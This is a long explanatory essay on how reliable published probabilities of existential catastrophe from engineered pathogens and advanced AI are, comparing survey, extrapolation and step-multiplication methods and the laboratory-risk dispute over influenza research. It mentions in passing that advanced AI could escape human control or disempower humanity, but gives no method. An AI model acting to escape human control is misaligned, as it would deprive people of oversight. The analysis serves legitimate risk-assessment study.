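# How Reliable Are Estimates of the Probability of Existential Catastrophe from Engineered Pathogens and Advanced AI?

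## What an estimate of existential catastrophe states

An existential catastrophe is either the extinction of humanity or an event that permanently destroys most of its future prospects. Many researchers who study the subject believe that human technology now poses a greater risk of such an outcome than asteroids or volcanoes do. They devote much of their attention to two possible causes, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Engineered pathogens are disease agents that people deliberately alter or build, and they could be released by accident or in an attack. Advanced AI could escape human control, or people could use it to do enormous harm. Neither has caused such a catastrophe, but researchers, forecasters and company leaders publish probabilities that one of them will.

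Published estimates vary greatly. Michael Aird's (2020) database contains the median answers of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, as well as estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord and by James Fodor, who wrote a critical review of Ord's book. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, list Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's calculation of the risk from research on dangerous pathogens. Newer surveys cover AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces a question that 1,321 AI researchers answered in 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports an expert panel's answers from May and June 2026.

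| Risk | Source | Outcome | Horizon | Year | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Conference survey, median | Extinction (single biggest engineered pandemic) | By 2100 | 2008 | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Existential catastrophe (pandemic from research) | One year | 2017 | 0.0000016% to 0.00008% |
| Engineered pathogens | Ord | Existential catastrophe | By 2120 | 2020 | about 3% |
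| Engineered pathogens | Fodor | Extinction | 100 years | 2020 | 0.0002% |
| AI | Conference survey, median | Extinction | By 2100 | 2008 | 5% |
| AI | Ord | Existential catastrophe | By 2120 | 2020 | about 10% |
| AI | Fodor | Existential catastrophe (one pathway) | 100 years | 2020 | 0.05% |
| AI | AI researchers, median | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None given | 2023 | 5% |
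| AI | Forecasting Research Institute, experts' median | More than 10% of people dead within five years | By 2100 | 2026 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Ord's estimate for engineered pathogens is more than ten thousand times Fodor's, and for AI it is 200 times Fodor's. Some of this gap is disagreement about the risk, and some arises because the estimates cover different things. Fodor's pathogen estimate covers only extinction, while Ord's also covers outcomes in which people survive but humanity's future is ruined. Fodor's AI estimate leaves out misuse. We can tell how far two estimates disagree only if they share the same outcome, time horizon, assumptions about countermeasures, and conditions attached to the number.

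### Outcome, horizon, countermeasures and conditions

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) points out that a disaster would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone, in every kind of environment people inhabit, and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Global catastrophe is a looser term with no agreed threshold. One proposal starts at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, while forecasting studies mostly use the death within five years of more than 10% of the world's population, which today means over 800 million people.

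The number of deaths does not determine whether a catastrophe is existential. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the future but may survive in material comfort. So a person can, without contradiction, consider AI more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than to kill a tenth of humanity. A pandemic would probably be more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to cause an existential catastrophe, since a civilisation that lost a fifth of its people might well recover.

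Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the more clear-cut definition of existential catastrophe as extinction, partly because humanity will inevitably die out at some time. But under the wider definition, two people can expect exactly the same events and still disagree about whether the result counts as a ruined future, because that is a value judgement.

The choice of threshold can change an estimate enormously. In a 2015 report on global risks, which Rowe and Beard include in their list, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong estimated two probabilities for a global pandemic in the next 100 years. They gave a 5% chance of an impact large enough to set off a chain of events that could end in permanent collapse. They put the chance of permanent collapse or extinction itself at 0.0001%, which is 50,000 times lower.

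People often leave the outcome vague when they talk about AI. Their "p(doom)" is the probability they give to an AI-caused existential catastrophe, and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) there is no standard method for estimating it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, once put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). His figure has no end date and combines failures of the AI itself with misuse by people and states, so adding it to the table above would require guessing the entries for two columns.

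The time horizon is easier to state, but authors still leave it out. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave a probability for "future AI advances" with no date, so one respondent could have been thinking of 2040 and another of the year 3000. Compilers can also misreport the horizon. Aird thinks one published catalogue is mistaken in describing the 2008 conference answers as having no time frame, since the original wording appears to say 2100.

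Estimates usually don't state what they assume about countermeasures. One might give the risk if people go on as they do now, or the risk after governments and companies have reacted to early warnings. An estimate can also become wrong because people believe it and act on it. In the 2026 panel, some forecasters gave lower numbers because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, biosecurity experts forecast epidemics in a world where AI helps non-experts make viruses. They thought two measures together would bring the risk back close to its starting level: keeping advanced models proprietary and hardened against manipulation, and screening orders for synthetic genetic material.

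Conditional estimates mislead most when they are quoted without their conditions. A survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist. On that assumption, they gave an average probability of 18% to an "extremely bad" outcome, which the answer option described as existential catastrophe. Rowe and Beard summarise this as the chance that such AI would lead to extinction, which is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe. To get an unconditional probability, one has to multiply each conditional estimate by the probability of its condition and add the results. A reader who accepted the panel's estimates of 10% under rapid AI progress and 2% under slow progress, gave rapid progress a 30% chance and counted all other cases as slow would get 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%.

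Some published figures are not estimates. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change uses a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the century. Rowe and Beard explain that Stern needed a figure to decide how heavily to discount the future, and picked one that the review's readers would accept.

### Yearly and century risk

Authors who start from past events tend to produce a yearly risk, and authors who rely on judgement tend to state a risk per century. If the yearly probability p stays constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is

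P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The term in brackets is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for one year, and raising it to the power n gives the chance of avoiding it for n years. With p = 0.02% and n = 100, P is 1.98%, so multiplying a small yearly risk by 100 gives a good approximation of the risk per century. This overstates larger risks, since 1% a year comes to 63% per century, not 100%. Multiplying Millett and Snyder-Beattie's yearly range by 100 gives 0.00016% to 0.008% per century. Fodor's figure falls inside that range, and Ord's is about 400 times its upper end. The formula can also convert an estimate to a shorter period. The philosopher John Leslie's 30% risk of extinction is higher than Ord's one in six for all existential risks together, but it covers five centuries. Spread evenly, it is about 7% per century.

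The formula's weak point is its assumption that the risk is spread evenly across the century. Suppose that AI poses a 5% risk this century, all of it in the decade when machines first surpass people. The formula gives a yearly risk of 0.05%, but the actual risk would be about 0.5% a year in that decade and zero in every other year. The 2026 panel plainly did not assume a constant rate. For a scenario of rapid AI progress, the median expert gave 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. Extending the 2030 figure at a constant rate, from mid-2026 to the end of the century, would give about 15%.

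A different error arises when the rate is unknown. An analyst might think it equally likely that the yearly risk is 1% or zero. The average is 0.5% a year, which the formula converts to 39% per century. The correct answer is half of 63%, or about 32%, because a century of safety would be evidence that the risk had been zero.

### Frequency, belief and reliability

A frequency probability describes how often something has happened in a series of comparable cases, such as infections per year of laboratory work. A subjective probability describes how strongly someone believes that something will happen, and they revise it as evidence comes in. Human extinction has no series of past cases from which to calculate a frequency. *Why They Disagree* (2025) includes an objection based on this in its collection of arguments about AI risk, which is that a probability of AI doom is invalid because valid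 probabilities need prior occurrences and known mechanisms. The objection succeeds against an estimate presented as a measured rate, but it has less force against one offered as a degree of belief, which should be judged by the reasons given for it.

Those reasons matter a lot because the estimate continues to depend on the starting belief. Suppose one person starts at 1% and another at 0.01%, and both learn something four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Their beliefs rise to about 3.9% and 0.04%. Both have updated correctly, but they still differ by a factor of nearly a hundred. Their beliefs would converge if fresh evidence kept arriving, but it doesn't for unprecedented events.

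Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens does not help much either. If one did, there might be nobody left to check the estimates. A century without one would barely help to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.02% from one of 0.0002%. Such a century has a 98.0% chance under the higher figure and a 99.98% chance under the lower, so it would favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.02.

These estimates therefore cannot be checked against the outcome, so their reliability has to be judged by weaker tests. One test is whether the method uses the available evidence, opens its inputs to criticism and carries their uncertainty through to the result. Agreement between methods is also some evidence of reliability, provided that they do not share inputs. Aird warns that many of the people in the database had probably seen one another's estimates, so a cluster of similar numbers may largely reflect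 a single opinion.

A reliable estimate should also stay about the same when the question is reworded or asked again. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who put the loss of future value from failures to align AI with human aims at about 10%, called the figures "very made up" and said that a second interview would produce entirely different ones. Stability is only a minimum requirement, since a person can repeat a mistaken number for years. A further test is the estimator's record on related questions whose answers become known, such as those about AI milestones or disease outbreaks, though it is unknown whether skill at those carries over to forecasts for the end of the century.

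### The methods and their ratings

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) sorted the ways of producing such numbers into ten methods and rated each on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses scarce evidence, and uncertainty is how well it expresses doubt and counters bias. Accessibility is whether a small research group could apply it, and utility is whether its results help with policy and communication. The ratings are informal judgements, and an asterisk marks those in which Beard, Rowe and Fox had less confidence.

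| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
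| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Weighted averages of opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High/medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

The analytical arguments use almost no evidence about particular dangers. The best known, the doomsday argument, is based on the position of people now living in the sequence of all humans who will ever live. One version gives a chance below 2.5% that humanity will die out within 5,100 years, and another gives a 20% chance that it will die out within the next century.

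Extrapolation uses the historical record, either by taking the frequency of past events or by multiplying the probabilities of steps that have precedents. The arithmetic is clear, but the choice of data leaves much room for judgement. After comparing two estimates for extreme solar storms, one geophysicist could conclude only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Fault trees work backwards from a disaster through the combinations of failures that could produce it, and Bayesian networks add how those failures depend on one another. Other researchers adapt existing large scientific models, such as those of pandemic influenza, the climate or the paths of asteroids. This approach has the best quality ratings in the table, but only people who know such a model thoroughly can adapt it properly.

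The other five methods gather opinions. Structured elicitation, in which experts see one another's reasons and then revise their answers, scored best among them. Beard and colleagues wanted much more of it, above all for AI. One problem with prediction markets is that nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

Of the 66 sources in the review, 45% rested at least partly on the opinion of the author or of others, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Every source on AI was in that group, including one that also used a fault tree. Opinion is a respectable input in many sciences, but the reviewers objected to how little care went into these opinions. A few hours of training can teach most people to state their own uncertainty reliably, yet few of the estimators reported having had any.

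Estimates for AI still rest on judgement, but more of that judgement has become open to inspection since 2020. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to base starting probabilities for AI on classes of comparable past events. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 forecasters with strong records and 80 experts were asked about extinction.

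Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel were harsher in an earlier review, concluding in 2013 that researchers and commissions were calling the risk of extinction high without a single estimate from a rigorous and suitable method. They proposed ways to make personal judgement more disciplined. In one, the assessor records separately how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction. For example, an assessor might count human adaptability as 30% towards surviving the next thousand years and 10% against, leaving 60% uncommitted. Tonn and Stiefel also wanted a panel of experts to see the results of all the methods before giving an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues endorsed most of these recommendations but resisted the panel, fearing that it would blend different perspectives and lose what each contributed. They also found that nobody had yet implemented the proposals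 for personal judgement well.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied to the review with a more basic complaint, which GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* summarises. An existential catastrophe is by definition an event above some threshold of severity, so its probability is a product:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(severity reaches the threshold, given the event).

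Beard, Rowe and Fox had set the threshold at the collapse of civilisation. Most of the studies they reviewed estimate only the first factor, such as the chance of a nuclear war, so Baum argued that these studies do not quantify existential catastrophe at all. The reviewers had warned that many of their sources concerned lesser disasters, but the criticism still applies to anyone who quotes the numbers without that warning. Baum also noticed that the methods rated highest for quality were the hardest to use. Beard and colleagues accepted this trade-off in their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), but maintained that researchers could easily improve both quality and ease of use.

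Estimating the second factor takes research on whether survivors of a disaster could grow food, keep order and rebuild. For engineered pathogens, past accidents and attacks offer some evidence about how often a release might happen, but almost none about how likely a pandemic is to end civilisation permanently.

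## Extrapolating from past outbreaks, attacks and wars

No outbreak, attack or war has come close to killing everyone, but death tolls are recorded for many smaller ones. Researchers can fit a curve to how often events of each size have happened, then extend it to estimate the probability of an event larger than any on record. The estimate depends mostly on which curve they choose and what they assume about sizes beyond the data.

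### The power law

The usual choice is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls as a fixed power of that size:

P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−a).

X is the number of deaths in an event, x_min is the size at which the formula starts to apply, and the exponent a determines how quickly larger events become rarer. With an exponent of 0.5, an event ten times as large is about three times as rare, whatever the starting size. The probability therefore falls by a factor of about 32 between 10 deaths and 10,000, and by the same factor between 10,000 and 10 million. Researchers use this regularity to extend the curve to billions of deaths.

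Suppose we have a record of events that each killed at least 1,000 people, and we want the chance that such an event kills 8 billion, which is 8 million times as many. An exponent of 0.4 gives about 0.17% per event, and an exponent of 0.6 gives about 0.007%. This small change in the fitted exponent changes the answer by a factor of 24 because the formula applies the exponent across almost seven powers of ten.

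In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb fitted the tail of the distribution of deaths in 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. They found an exponent below 1, which means that an epidemic twice as large is less than twice as rare. Larger and larger epidemics therefore add more and more to the expected number of deaths, and the fitted distribution has an infinite average. The real average must be finite, since an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, but the result still means that the average of past death tolls is a poor guide to future ones. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb warns against basing decisions on that average or on a point estimate (a single number without a range).

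The book also gives a reason epidemics might follow a power law. Deaths in an outbreak that grows at a rate r for a time t are roughly proportional to e^(rt), so a modest increase in the growth rate can greatly increase the death toll. If growth rates vary between outbreaks according to an exponential distribution, in which very high rates are very rare, death tolls follow a power law. But exponential growth cannot continue once most people have been infected, so this mechanism fails for outbreaks large enough to threaten extinction.

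### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three models

The best-known attempt to apply this method to extinction is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). It presents three separate models of the risk from biological weapons and dangerous research, only one of which uses a power law.

The survey model's range, 0.05% to 2% per century, comes from the 2008 conference. The upper end is the median answer for an engineered pandemic, but the lower end is the median answer for a natural one.

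The laboratory model starts with an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that accidents in American research on potential pandemic pathogens have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of starting a global pandemic each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon had judged about as serious as accidents, and multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe, a figure they describe as "somewhat arbitrary" but very conservative.

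For the power-law model, they took an exponent of 0.5 from earlier research on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons and started the curve at a single death. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 1 in 70,000. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack on this scale would end in extinction, for example because society broke down afterwards.

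They repeated the calculation for war, using a record of 97 wars between 1820 and 1997 and an exponent of 0.41. On these figures, about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would be responsible in 10% of wars this deadly, and that 10% of those wars would end in extinction.

| Model | Frequency of the starting event | Assumed final step | Yearly risk |
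|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | None needed | None, since participants estimated extinction directly | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 5,000 |
| Laboratory | 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year | 1 in 10,000 pandemics | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 1.25 million |
| Power law, terrorism | One attack a year | 10% of attacks that kill over 5 billion | 1 in 700,000 |
| Power law, war | One war every two years | 10% of biological wars that kill over 5 billion | 1 in 2 million |

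The highest figure is about 12,500 times the lowest, partly because the estimates cover different dangers. The conference participants could consider any technology that might exist by 2100. The laboratory model covers one kind of research at roughly the scale it had when Gryphon Scientific assessed it, and the power-law model assumes that attacks and wars will continue at their historical rates.

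The other reason is that the final steps are guesses. If one laboratory pandemic in 100 caused an existential catastrophe, rather than one in 10,000, the laboratory model would give an annual probability between 1 in 625,000 and 1 in 12,500. That range would overlap with the survey model's and lie entirely above the power-law model's.

The guesses also conflict with each other. Gryphon Scientific estimated that an escaped, naturally occurring influenza strain could kill 4 million to 80 million people. On the terrorism curve, an event that has killed 4 million has a 2.8% chance of killing more than 5 billion, and a tenth of those cases would end in extinction. The chance of extinction is therefore 0.28%, which is 28 times the 1 in 10,000 in the laboratory model. Diseases that escape from laboratories may differ from those used in attacks, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie give no reason for a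 gap of this size.

The starting frequency in the terrorism calculation is also doubtful. It comes from lists of 24 biological crimes and 42 terrorist incidents over about four decades, which include hoaxes, threats and attacks that hurt nobody. Only one of the terrorist incidents killed anyone (the anthrax letters of 2001, with five deaths), and the crimes caused one death in total. Because the curve starts at one death, the formula should use the rate of fatal attacks, which is closer to one every twenty years. This would lower the result about twentyfold.

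The exponent has a similar problem. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite the nerve agent attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example of over 1,000 casualties, but those attacks killed 22 people and injured thousands. So the curve seems to mix injuries with deaths. It also mixes gas with disease, although gas cannot spread between people as a disease can.

### Beyond the largest recorded event

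Extrapolation is most trustworthy when it stays close to the data. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) uses simulations to estimate a 2% to 3% annual chance of an event on the scale of COVID-19. Another study, reported in Terra Daily's *Risk for global pandemics higher than previously thought, study finds*, considered such a pandemic likely within 59 years, which corresponds to between 1% and 2% a year, so the two estimates differ by at most a factor of three.

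Extinction is much further from the data. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed more than 50 million people, and today's population of 8 billion is up to 160 times that number. The gap is wider for biological weapons. The deadliest attack in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's data, a Japanese attack in China that set off a regional outbreak, killed an estimated 30,000 people. Extinction would require over 250,000 times as many deaths, and there are no events in between to test whether the curve still holds.

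Different curves can fit the same data but imply very different probabilities of extreme events. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), Corral reanalysed Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics, fitting a power law with an exponent of 0.344 to those with more than about 33,000 deaths. If that curve held for all larger death tolls, 1.4% of such epidemics would kill more than 8 billion people. He also fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. It matched the data almost as closely but gave lower probabilities for the most extreme events. His longer analysis, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), concludes that the data are compatible with a power law but provide no evidence for one, and that other distributions may fit better.

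Under some distributions, extinction is practically impossible. Beard and colleagues note that one study of influenza pandemics assumed an exponential distribution of deaths. If pandemics followed such a distribution and killed 10 million people on average, the chance that one of them killed 8 billion would be e^(−800), a decimal point followed by 347 zeros before the first nonzero digit. That number isn't credible, because it leaves out the possibility that the distribution is wrong, but it shows that an extrapolated risk can depend heavily on the choice of curve.

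A power law can also fit most of the record but fail for the largest events. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, fitted power laws to the share of the world's population that epidemics killed each year, using only the most severe years for some of the fits. It concluded that the risk of extinction from a pandemic is not astronomically low, at least before considering evidence other than the death tolls. In earlier analyses of wars and terrorist attacks, the same author had found that their risk of extinction is astronomically low. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's war calculation, by contrast, implies that one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people.

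A commenter on *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* processed the same epidemic data differently and found that a power law with a cut-off fitted well. The cut-off made the most extreme outcomes much less likely. Without it, the curve predicted more pandemics as severe as those of 1918 and COVID-19 than the data contained. The commenter also argued that deaths should be totalled over a whole pandemic rather than counted by year, since the worst pandemics have lasted several years.

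Even a correct curve for deaths would not give the probability of extinction. An attack that killed 5 billion people today would leave about 3 billion alive. Taken literally, the terrorism curve implies that about 80% of such attacks would go on to kill all 8 billion. For this last step, Millett and Snyder-Beattie replace the curve with their own guess of 10%. Their result is proportional to this guess, so a guess of 0.1% would make it 100 times lower.

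Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that European diseases killed 98% of the Western Abenaki in North America, who had no immunity to them. A loss on that scale worldwide would still leave 160 million people. To kill the survivors, a disease would have to reach remote communities, overcome rare genetic resistance and defeat every countermeasure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie know of only one mammal species that disease has wiped out, a rat on Christmas Island. But the record of natural extinctions gives limited reassurance about engineered pathogens, because natural selection tends not to favour pathogens that are both extremely lethal and extremely contagious, while people could try to build one.

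All these calculations assume that the conditions that produced the past record will stay the same, but they have already changed. The world had only about a billion people in 1820, when the war record starts, so no war could have killed 5 billion until late in the twentieth century. Elsewhere in their paper, Millett and Snyder-Beattie adjust for such changes. They counted 18 known or suspected uses of biological weapons by states in 85 years, or about 20% a year, then halved that rate because most cases came before the treaty banning these weapons and many happened during wars between great powers.

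Millett and Snyder-Beattie do not adjust for technology, which they call the main source of future risk, because estimating its effect would have required more contentious arguments. If designing and making a pathogen became cheap, both the number of people able to attack and the damage they could do might rise. Better vaccines, treatments and surveillance would reduce the risk. We can't tell from past attacks which effect will be larger. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their models conservative because they leave technology out, but the true risk could still be much lower than the models estimate if the probability of more severe events falls faster than a power law.

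### Catastrophes that leave no observers

The record also has a gap that better data collection could never fill, because nobody can look back on human extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this makes history look safer than it was, and they called the set of histories that nobody could observe the anthropic shadow. The philosopher Teruji Thomas examines whether they were right in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024).

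In their example, each generation has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and people have only a 10% chance of surviving one. A generation then has a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive and a 50% chance of no eruption. Of the generations that survive, only 1 in 11 will have had an eruption, so survivors who look back will find a rate 5.5 times lower than the true one.

Thomas accepts the arithmetic but argues that it ignores the evidence that people have survived for so long. In a record of 22 generations with two eruptions, the observed rate is 1 in 11. The chance of surviving all 22 generations would be about 1 in 500,000 if the true rate were 50%, but about 15% if it were 1 in 11. Survival is therefore strong evidence for a low rate, and this cancels the bias exactly. Someone who sees eruptions in 1 generation out of 11 over a long period should conclude that the true rate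 is about 1 in 11.

Thomas illustrates the point by imagining an observer on Mars whose existence does not depend on what happens on Earth. She has the same geological evidence as people on Earth, and they have no reason to draw a different conclusion from it. The argument seems right for this model, though Thomas acknowledges that a full analysis depends on contested views about how to reason from one's own existence.

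Humanity's long survival is evidence that the risk of extinction from natural causes is low. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the natural extinction risk were 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about 1 in 500 million, while at 0.1% it would be 13%. The record for engineered pathogens is too short to provide similar evidence, because genetic engineering is only about fifty years old. Even if it had posed a 1% risk of extinction every year, humanity would have had a 60% chance of surviving those years.

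The argument from long survival puts an upper limit on the risk of extinction, but not on the risk that a pandemic permanently ends civilisation, because civilisation did not exist for most of the 200,000 years. It is also little help in estimating the risk of lesser catastrophes. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, considers natural pandemics that kill tens to hundreds of millions of people. Because history records almost none, earlier analysts had inferred that they are rare and concluded that artificial pathogens deserve more attention.

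Manheim objects that this inference does not account for selection biases in which events appear in the record, or for changes in the underlying risk over time, which mean that a low rate in the past need not imply a low rate today. He concludes that the probability of a very large natural pandemic is more uncertain than the record suggests, but he does not conclude that it is high. Thomas's reply to the anthropic shadow does not resolve these uncertainties, because other selection biases remain and Thomas's model assumes a constant rate.

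Near misses could add some information. Beard and colleagues mention a proposal by Gordon Woo to analyse events that almost became disasters, since a short record is likely to contain too few very rare events. For example, a disaster with a 0.1% chance each year has a 90% chance of not occurring in a century. But someone must judge how close each near miss came to disaster.

### Thorstad's criticism and the case for rough numbers

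The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised high estimates of biological risk in a long series of essays. Thorstad (2023), *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, argues that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models give little credible support to their estimates, even though many of these are orders of magnitude below those of prominent effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good). He also thinks power-law estimates of existential risk from biology face serious difficulties. Gryphon Scientific's report, which supplies the inputs for the laboratory model, is about a thousand pages long but does not mention existential risk, and the largest death toll it models is 80 million.

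The weaknesses of the final steps support much of this criticism. But Thorstad also uses the models as evidence against Ord, noting that even the most favourable published power-law estimate is far below Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. The terrorism calculation gives 0.014% per century, about 1/240 of Ord's figure. This comparison shows that Ord needs reasons other than the historical record, but it cannot show that his figure is too high, because the models have little support and leave out the technological change on which he relies.

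A disagreement over natural pandemics shows how much an estimate can depend on its reference class, the set of past events treated as similar enough to the one in question. Ord gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that a natural pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. Thorstad replied that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of the COVID-19 pandemic would produce even one such catastrophe. A commenter answered that the comparison should be with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of which might kill more than half of the people they infect. The commenter's reference class is better, but the commenter did not know how many pandemics in it would be that deadly, and nobody can work that out from the death toll of COVID-19.

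Millett and Snyder-Beattie did not claim to have measured the risk. They wrote that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and they defended them as good enough for comparing the cost-effectiveness of different investments. They imagined spending $250 billion on health systems around the world over a century and calculated the cost of each year of life saved as

C / (N × L × R),

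where C is the cost, N is the expected number of events per century, L is the number of life-years lost in each event, and R is the fraction of the risk that the spending removes. For extinction they set L at 10^16 life-years, which includes future generations for over a million years, and R at only 1%. The lowest estimate from the laboratory model then gives a cost of about $1,600 per life-year. Preventing attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people costs at least $250,000 per life-year, even though they assumed that the same spending would cut those deaths by 20%.

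This defence can tolerate large errors, but on their own assumptions, preventing extinction stops being the better investment if the probability of extinction is below about 1 in 10 billion a year. All of their estimates are well above that threshold, but a distribution with a cut-off or an exponential tail could easily put the risk below it. Thorstad notes that the probabilities of some catastrophes may be as low as 10^(−20) or 10^(−50). So the conclusion that rough numbers are good enough still depends on the tail being heavy, or on guesses like the 1 in 10,000.

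The defence is also much weaker for a government that gives little weight to distant generations. Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated the calculation with future benefits discounted by 5% a year and compared the results with a common limit on health care spending, $100,000 per life-year. The spending stays within that limit only if the risk of extinction is above about 0.026% per century. The survey model's figures are all above this threshold, while those from the laboratory and power-law models are all below it.

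## Multiplying the steps from a laboratory or an attacker to a pandemic

Another way to estimate the risk from engineered pathogens is to divide the route to a pandemic into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. Good records exist for some of the steps, even though they don't for the whole sequence. Laboratories report infections among their staff, for example, and governments count people with science degrees. For laboratory accidents, the expected number of pandemics per year is

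N × p(infection) × p(spread),

where N is the number of laboratories doing dangerous research, p(infection) is the yearly chance that a worker in one of them catches the pathogen, and p(spread) is the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic. For attacks, N is the number of people with the necessary means, and the steps are the chance that one of them tries in a given year, the chance of making and releasing a pathogen, and the chance that it spreads widely. Multiplying by the average number of deaths in a pandemic then gives expected deaths per year.

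Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps. For example, p(spread) should cover only infections that got past a laboratory's safeguards, and these may be the ones that nobody noticed.

### The dispute over laboratory-made influenza

In 2014 the US government paused funding for new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and roughly calculated the risk. American records showed four infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. For the chance that an infection would spread widely, the paper cited a simulation in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler et al., 2013), which gave 10% to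 20%, and simpler models, which gave 5% to 60%. Multiplying the infection rate by the wider range gave an estimated 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year.

They also tried older records from one American institute, which count hours of work. These gave 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker per year. For a laboratory with ten full-time workers, that is about 50 times the estimate from the first set of records.

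To estimate deaths, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. These inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The published range is 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the 2 million is probably a mistake for 20 million, the number that yields their minimum of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam whose team did experiments of this kind, replied in 2015. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, kept the structure of the calculation but changed the inputs to fit his own laboratory. He concluded that an infection there would spread to others far less than once every 33 billion years. His estimate per laboratory-year is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and the changes that produce this gap can be separated:

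| Fouchier's change | Reduction in risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one infection instead of four, since none of the four involved a virus | 4-fold | US records |
| Ten people with access, instead of an average of 34 | 3.4-fold | His laboratory's staffing |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10-fold | Assumption |
| Vaccination prevents infections | 2.9-fold | Studies of healthy adults |
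| Antiviral drugs prevent infections | 5-fold | Studies of early treatment |
| Vaccinated and treated workers release less virus | 100-fold | Assumption, with some supporting studies |
| Quarantine cuts contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100-fold | Laboratory policy |
| Viruses adapted to ferrets spread less well among people | 2-fold | Assumption |

The first five changes lower the chance of infection about 2,000-fold, and the other three lower the chance of spread 20,000-fold. Most of the gap comes from three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s. Without them, the two estimates would differ about 400-fold. Daniel Rozell, who has written a book on risk analysis, told Undark that reasonable, well-informed people often reach entirely different assessments from the same data.

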